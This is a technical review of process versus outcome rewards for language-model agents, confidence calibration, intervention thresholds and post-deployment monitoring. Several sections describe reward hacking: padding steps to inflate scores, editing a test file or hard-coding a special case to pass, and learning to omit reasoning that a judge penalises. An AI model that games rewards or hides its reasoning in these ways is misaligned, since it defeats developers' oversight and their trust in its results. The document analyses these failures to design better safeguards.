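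The belief reward worked best with a weight of 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. The logarithmic reward has no upper limit, so a rise in b_t from one in a million to one in a hundred earns 9.2 before weighting. Auzina and colleagues reward only rises, so rises and falls no longer cancel out, and an agent whose belief falls and then rises again can in principle gain reward. This version still trained better than one that also penalised falls, because large negative rewards destabilised training. The agents also repeated fewer questions as training went on, so they did not visibly exploit this.

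This method needs a single known answer. A software bug usually has many valid repairs, and rewarding the agent's belief in one would penalise the others. For such tasks, the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several alternatives. One uses automatic checks where possible and a language model's judgment for the remaining turns, and it outperformed either reward alone. Another, SWEET-RL, trains a critic that sees information hidden from the agent. ITPO adapts PRIME's log-ratio rewards to tutoring and recommendation conversations, but Oh and colleagues point out that such log-ratios do not give the exact reward in an interactive setting.

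These three direct comparisons support combining process and outcome rewards for small models, with at most 9 billion parameters. The effect may differ in models that already succeed often enough to learn from outcomes.

### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, on rule-based checks of the final answer and its format. On the 2024 AIME exam, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for leaving out PRMs:

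- General reasoning has no clear unit that counts as one step.
- Judging whether a step is correct is hard. Labels from models may be unreliable, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned PRM leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to raise the score without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and says its failed attempts do not prove that PRMs can't work. Liu and colleagues likewise find that the advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning than in selecting solutions.

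The first objection, that steps are hard to define, is weaker for agents because each turn is a natural step. The second, that steps are hard to judge, applies mainly to PRMs for step correctness, since PRIME and the belief rewards learn from outcomes and don't need anyone to judge individual steps. The third, reward hacking, is the most serious and also applies to learned outcome models. DeepSeek used a reward model for human preferences in only the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in its final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

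### How a model exploits step scores

A PRM used for selection scores a fixed set of attempts. But training keeps producing new attempts and reinforces those that score well, so even rare errors in the PRM can become common.

If raw step scores are added up, a model can easily exploit the reward by adding harmless steps. If each such step scores 0.9, ten restatements of the task earn 9.0, far more than an outcome reward of 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) cites this accumulation of errors as the motivation for PURE, which transforms the step scores before using them. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's probability of success, the model learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. Rewarding the change in probability removes this incentive, because a restatement that leaves the estimate at 0.9 earns 0.

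An agent can still exploit rewards for changes in the estimate if it finds text that raises the estimate without helping. Suppose a confident but empty summary moves the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9, and the attempt then fails. The last action earns 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the agent gains nothing over the whole attempt. But if training credits each step only with its own change, it reinforces the summary by +0.6 and penalizes the last action instead. Training methods that rely more on individual step scores are therefore more exposed to errors in those scores.

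Updating the PRM during training is the main reply to this objection. Cui and colleagues measured a PRM's accuracy by how often it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one. A frozen PRM, trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples, started with high accuracy but became less accurate as training went on, while the updated PRMs improved. Updating took 151 seconds per round, about 22% of the total time, so DeepSeek's point about extra computation stands. Updating also works only as well as the outcome labels, because a PRM trained on a faulty test will learn to reward whatever passes it.

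### When outcome data are enough

Theory offers some support for training on outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method finds the step rewards whose totals best fit the recorded outcomes, then trains on those. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n),

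where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, M the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. If the new policy reaches some situation and takes some action there ten times as often as the recorded attempts did, C is at least 10.

Learning from outcome data is therefore harder than learning from step data by at most a polynomial factor in H, the number of steps. That factor can still be large, since keeping the bound constant takes data in proportion to H³. Going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the number of attempts by 1,000, although the bound may overstate how much data training needs.

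The coverage condition is the harder one for language-model agents to meet. The result is powerful when many attempts pass through the same situations, as in a board game. But if a situation includes the agent's whole history, the last situation and action identify the entire attempt, so covering all situations means covering all attempts. C can then grow exponentially with the length of an attempt.

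Jia and colleagues also prove that the change in any policy's probability of success after each step is a valid process reward, but that rewarding the probability itself can lead to worse behaviour. This is consistent with the shaping theorem and with the behaviour of the model that only rephrased its questions.

Results for other settings favour step feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that for some problems, an agent that has to collect its own data needs exponentially more of it when it sees only outcomes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap for training a verifier, where step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that grows like n/ln n for a chain of n steps. The thesis puts this factor at 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, but these figures assume a constant multiplier of 1, which the theorem doesn't establish.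 The result also applies only to chains without redundant steps, which agents that recover from their mistakes don't produce.

### The safety argument for supervising the process

An outcome reward rewards any attempt that passes the test. The shop agent could pass by editing the test file or by adding a special rule for orders of exactly 50 euros. With process supervision, a developer can penalise such a step even when the attempt succeeds, and can reward reasoning that people can follow and approve of. Uesato and colleagues' early results on faulty steps in solutions with right answers give some support for this.

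Part of that benefit comes from catching false passes, which is also possible with better outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on outcome labels from a large PRM. These models chose noticeably better solutions than models trained on final-answer checks, but models trained on step labels did better still.

Rewarding steps for changes in the chance of success does not provide this protection. If editing the test file raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, that step gets a reward of +0.6. Under the conditions of the shaping theorem, such rewards do not change which behaviour is best, so if cheating was the best strategy without them, it still is. The safety argument holds only if the reward depends on whether the step is acceptable and changes which behaviour earns the most reward overall.

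How well such a reward works depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge detects the cheating step with probability d and subtracts a penalty P. Cheating then gets an average reward of 0.9 − dP and honest work gets 0.3, so honest work gets the higher reward only if dP is above 0.6. With a penalty of 1, the judge has to detect more than 60% of cases. If the agent learns to disguise the step and d falls to 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 3.

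With large penalties, even rare false alarms can outweigh the outcome reward. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of honest steps and each flag carries a penalty of 3, an honest 30-step attempt loses an average of 30 × 0.02 × 3 = 1.8. This is more than the outcome reward of 1, so the agent would do better to stop at once. The 2% rate is optimistic, since even the best judge that Fan and colleagues tested in early 2026 disagreed with experts far more often.

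If a judge scores the written reasoning, the agent can also learn to leave out the thoughts that the judge penalises and still take the same actions. DeepSeek had a different reason for not constraining the content of R1-Zero's reasoning. It expected human-defined patterns to limit what the model could discover.

A developer who trains against a judge should keep some checks out of the reward. Cui and colleagues test whether the PRM still ranks correct attempts above incorrect ones, which shows when its scores are drifting away from the outcomes. This check can't reveal cheating that the outcome test also accepts. To find such cheating, people have to read a sample of the steps, including some that the judge scored highly, and compare their own labels with the judge's scores as training proceeds.

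## When to continue, stop, retry or hand over

A developer can't act on a probability of success without knowing what success is worth and what failure costs. Suppose a successful repair is worth 10 and a failed one costs 20. With success probability p, submitting the repair has an expected value of

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20,

which is positive only when p is above 2/3. In general, acting pays when p is above cost / (gain + cost).

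In the invented set of 100 attempts used earlier to explain the scores, the agent reported a confidence of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. With the raw reports, 80 attempts pass the threshold of 2/3. Of these, 32 succeed and 48 fail, for a total of 320 − 960 = −640. Recalibration converts the reports to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so no attempt passes and the total is 0. Recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.64, so the whole difference in the totals comes from calibration.

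An agent may still act after recalibration. If each failure subtracts only 5 from the total, the threshold for acting falls to 1/3. All 100 raw reports exceed it, and acting on all of them yields 360 − 320 = 40. After recalibration, only the 40 attempts first rated 0.9 exceed it, and acting on those yields 200 − 100 = 100.

Continuing needs a different threshold from submitting. Suppose the remaining work costs 2 and a reliable final check would let the developer discard a bad repair for free. Continuing is then worthwhile whenever the success probability is above 0.2. The cost of the steps already taken doesn't matter, because stopping would not recover it.

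Handing over to a person is worthwhile only if that person is likely to do better. Lin and colleagues describe a rule from research on *learning to defer*, under which the model hands over when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose a correct repair gains 10, a wrong one loses 20, and the person's work costs 4. If the person succeeds 90% of the time, handing over is worth 9 − 2 − 4 = 3, and the agent should submit its own repair only when its chance of success, p, is above 0.77. If the bug is obscure and the person would fix it only 60% of the time, handing over is worth 6 − 8 − 4 = −6. An agent with a 50% chance of fixing it would lose 5 on average, so it should leave the bug alone.

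Two attempts with the same chance of success can also call for different decisions. After step 4 of the shop repair, the chance of success was 0.15, but handing over to a more thorough agent could raise it to about 0.90. Another attempt might have the same 0.15 chance because the agent has overwritten the only copy of a file, in which case handing over wouldn't help. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that the decision to intervene should depend on how much intervening would improve the result. A threshold on the risk of failure gives the best decisions only if the benefit of intervening rises with that risk.

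### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among the accepted cases, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is informative, usually lowers risk as well. In the 100 attempts:

| Lowest report accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
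|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 64% |

Recalibration would change the first column but not the other two. No threshold for this agent keeps failures to at most a third of accepted attempts, unless it accepts nothing. Reaching that level would require a better ranking or a better agent.

Hathidara measured this trade-off for the Qwen2.5-7B agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, using reports from the first three steps. The success rate across these steps was 20%. Among the 10% with the highest confidence, it was 49% before calibration training and between 56% and 66% afterwards. Among the top 25%, it rose from 36% to between 42% and 45%. The best result is still just short of the 2/3 needed in the repair example. Within the top 10%, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, so Hathidara advises treating high reports as one band instead of trusting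 the very highest.

### Pausing during the work

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced AUQ, a method that intervenes while the agent is working:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts. The confidence and the explanation stay in its history.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
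3. Otherwise, the program holds the action back and asks the model to address the doubts it has just described. It samples three new proposals.
4. The program adds up the confidence behind each distinct action and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the shop agent proposes submitting its repair but reports low confidence. Two of the new proposals are to open the invoice file, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, and one is to submit, with a confidence of 0.95. Adding the confidences for each action gives 1.50 for opening the file and 0.95 for submitting, so the program chooses to open the file. If the agent has been given only its most recent steps and the result is still below the threshold, the program loads the full history and repeats the reflection.

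AUQ's prompt asks for "your confidence level" without naming an event, which makes it hard to choose the threshold from costs and gains.

### Restarting after the work

Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, wait until a web-research agent has finished:

1. The agent gives its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer is right.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the program returns the answer.
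3. Otherwise, the agent starts the task again, up to a limit of ten attempts.
4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the program returns the answer with the highest confidence.

In one version, the agent restarts from scratch. In another, it receives a summary of the earlier search. In a third, BrowseConf-Neg, it receives the rejected answers and an instruction to find a different one.

Ou and colleagues used 500 separate questions to find the lowest confidence threshold at which accepted answers were more accurate than average by a set percentage. If average accuracy is 40% and the required gain is 20%, at least 48% of accepted answers must be right. This method works even for overconfident models because it doesn't treat the reported confidence as a probability. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was right only 53% of the time when it reported a confidence between 90 and 94. The threshold can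 still reject right answers, and in one case the program restarted after a right answer with a confidence of 92.

The table shows accuracy in percent on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 (1) | 38.0 (1) | 29.5 (1) | 51.1 (1) |
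| Majority vote | 47.5 (10) | 50.5 (10) | 36.7 (10) | 59.9 (10) |
| Restart from scratch | 52.1 (3.8) | 51.6 (2.3) | 41.3 (5.7) | 59.2 (3.4) |
| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5 (3.9) | 54.0 (2.4) | 41.8 (5.7) | 54.3 (3.7) |

Restarting from scratch took far fewer attempts than a majority vote, yet beat it in three of the four cases and nearly matched it in the fourth. BrowseConf-Neg scored about five points lower than a plain restart in the last column, possibly because some of the rejected answers were right and its instruction steered the agent away from them.

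### The two methods at equal step budgets

*Last Step Matters* compares AUQ and BrowseConf-Neg on two models and three sets of research questions, counting every step, including AUQ's reflections and BrowseConf-Neg's repeated attempts. At similar numbers of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate in all six combinations, and its accuracy rose with each additional retry.

The quality of the confidence signal at different times helps explain this result. Suppose a program flags a run as failing when confidence is below a threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that fail, and *recall* is the share of failing runs that are flagged. The first two columns of results are averages over five models and three sets of questions. The last two convert these averages into approximate counts for 100 runs, of which 62 fail and 38 succeed.

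| When and threshold | Precision | Recall | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 60 | 33 |
| End, 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 29 | 2 |
| End, 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 47 | 6 |

A threshold of 0.9 applied halfway through a run would interrupt almost every run, including 33 of the 38 that would have succeeded. Applied at the end, the same threshold flags three quarters of the failures and causes only about 6 good answers to be retried.

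The comparison may understate what AUQ can do because it used a threshold of 0.8. It describes this as the original setting, but Zhang and colleagues used 0.85 by default and 0.95 for research tasks. In one of their ALFWorld tests, where the agent could see only its last five steps, success rose from 72.9% at a threshold of 0.80 to 82.9% at 0.85 and 88.6% at 0.95. The number of model calls went from 1,850 to 1,815 and then to 4,149. In web research, though, a higher threshold would mostly make AUQ reflect at nearly every step, without making the halfway signal any more informative.

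### Where pausing worked

Zhang and colleagues' own results are more favourable. On 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, AUQ raised success from 63.6% to 74.3%, and on 140 WebShop tasks from 29.3% to 42.9%. Success was only 66.4% and 33.4% when the agent reflected at every step without using confidence, and 69.5% and 37.1% when it sampled six proposals at every step and took a majority vote.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. Without AUQ, the agent found the bowl and then spent the rest of its 50 steps picking it up, looking at it and putting it back. With AUQ, a confidence of 0.80 triggered a reflection at step 3. The agent noted in its explanation that no lamp was in sight, so it went to look for one and completed the task after about ten actions.

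This kind of failure suits AUQ because the agent was stuck in a loop and needed a prompt to leave it. Web-research agents often change direction without a prompt, so a reflection adds less and may interrupt a search that would have recovered. The studies also used different models and compared their methods with different alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compared AUQ with Reflexion, which learns from failed attempts at the same task and reached 67.9% on ALFWorld. They didn't test restarts triggered by low final confidence, so it is still unknown whether BrowseConf's rule would beat AUQ on household tasks.

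AUQ also improved research reports slightly. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, it raised the score of a Gemini 2.5 Pro system from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the reports. These scores measure qualities such as insight and readability, whereas *Last Step Matters* counted right answers to factual questions, so the two results don't contradict each other.

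Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues found that reflection often raised confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones, and they call this "delusional confirmation". A developer who uses the agent's final confidence to decide whether to restart should therefore recalibrate it after adding reflection.

### Testing an intervention on a small sample

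An accurate failure predictor can still make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks from two question-answering benchmarks. When the critic predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's history. Even in the best case, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% on HotpotQA and from 46.7% to 16.7% on GAIA.

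The net effect depends on three rates:

- p, the share of tasks that fail without the intervention
- r, the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes
- d, the share of successes that it turns into failures

The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when p is above d / (r + d). For AUQ on ALFWorld, the published outcomes correspond to 20 rescued tasks out of 51 failures and 5 lost tasks out of 89 successes. This gives r = 0.39 and d = 0.06, so the intervention helps whenever more than about 13% of tasks fail. The actual failure rate was 36%.

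Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before deployment. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. Because p was above the required failure rate of 82%, the pilot results pointed to a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

A pilot of this size can detect a disaster such as MiniMax's but not a small gain. In the ALFWorld pilot, the agent would succeed at only about five of the 50 tasks in any one run, so the estimate of d is very rough. Randomness also affects r and d, because an agent that repeats a task without intervention will sometimes succeed where it failed before, or the reverse. Running the unassisted agent twice shows how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

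### Before an action that nobody can undo

Waiting for the final confidence report works in web research because reading pages changes nothing. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that another action can reverse, and those that can't practically be reversed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an unsure agent usually proceeds without saying so, leaving people with no record of its assumptions and no chance to correct them.

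Suppose the shop agent has repaired the code and is about to refund every customer who paid shipping by mistake. Reporting low confidence after the payments won't recover the money. If a correct set of refunds is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 490, the threshold for going ahead is a success probability of 490/500 = 0.98. Showing that the agent's success rate is at least that high would take about 150 past cases with no failures, because an agent with a rate of exactly 0.98 would have no failures in 150 cases only about 5% of the time. Few developers have that much evidence, so most shouldn't approve such an action on stated confidence alone.

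Some of the facts behind the refunds are easier to check than the agent's chance of success. The program can list the orders, confirm that each came to exactly 50 euros and included a shipping charge, look for earlier refunds and compare the total with the shop's accounts. It can then pay one refund as a trial. These checks test whether the step is correct, which doesn't require predicting how the whole task will end.

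A critic such as the Critic Experience Bank can also score an action before the agent takes it, and Zeng and colleagues report that these scores improved decisions about which actions to execute. The score is only one of several checks, because an action can advance the task and still have unacceptable side effects.

*POLAR* (2026) works out a concrete recovery sequence for people to inspect before they approve an action. Other systems it describes record an agent's actions and undo them in reverse order after a failure, so people can audit the recovery only afterwards. If POLAR can't find a recovery sequence, that is a good reason to ask a person.

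A program can also hold an action until the agent provides evidence. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. One safeguard blocked destructive commands until either the agent cited evidence that others could check or the user confirmed a second time. With GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this safeguard reduced this over-correction by about 72%. The agents still confessed to mistakes they hadn't made, but far fewer of these confessions led to damage.

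An agent that waits before asking for help can gather more evidence, but as Lin and colleagues point out, a person can recover less once the agent has taken irreversible actions. The best time to ask is often just before the first irreversible action. If step-level estimates are too unreliable to decide when to ask, the developer can reserve whole classes of actions, such as payments and deletions, for people.

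### Monitoring after deployment

After deployment, people usually review the attempts that the agent marks as doubtful. This is sensible for catching errors but misleading for measuring them. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks:

| Reported confidence | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Low | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

If people review only the low-confidence attempts, they find 120 failures and miss 160. Applying the reviewed group's failure rate to all tasks gives 60%, and assuming that all the other attempts succeeded gives 12%, but the true rate is 28%. The reviews also provide no evidence about whether high confidence is justified, even though the agent acts without supervision when it reports high confidence.

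The remedy is to audit a random sample at every confidence level. With 100 audits in each group, reviewers would find about 20 failures among the high-confidence attempts and 60 among the low-confidence ones. Each high-confidence audit represents eight attempts and each low-confidence audit represents two, so the estimated total is 20 × 8 + 60 × 2 = 280 failures. Reviewers should judge the attempts without seeing the agent's confidence, which could influence them.

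Interventions also hide outcomes. If a person takes over every doubtful attempt and completes it, the records show a success but not whether the agent would have succeeded alone. Where failure is harmless, the developer can let a small random share of these attempts continue without help. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a threshold that adjusts itself using feedback on accepted outputs. It can respond to a rise in errors, but this feedback can't show how many good outputs the threshold rejects.

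Developers should also track calibration separately for each type of task. Suppose an agent reports 0.80 confidence on both code repairs and refunds, but succeeds at 95% of the repairs and 65% of the refunds. If the two types are equally common, the pooled success rate is 80%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, every refund would be approved even though 35% of them fail.

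Any change to the model, the prompt or the tools calls for a new check. Vasudev and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to their critic's predictions for each agent. The best values were 1.05 for MiniMax-M2.1, 2.27 for Qwen-3-8B and 8.81 for GLM-4.7, so a correction for one agent would have been badly wrong for another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) likewise does not guarantee that its acceptance thresholds will hold when the data change. The cause of a change may also lie outside the model. Lin and colleagues cite a study of safety-critical systems in which outdated data, unclear handovers to people and delays contributed more to several failures than model errors did.

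Detecting a change takes many audits. If the success rate of high-confidence attempts drops from 0.80 to 0.70 after an update, the difference has a standard error of 0.06 with 100 audits before and 100 after, so the drop could still be chance. With 200 on each side, the standard error is 0.04. Until the developer has enough results, it is safer to send more of the updated agent's work to people, including some attempts in which the agent reports high confidence.
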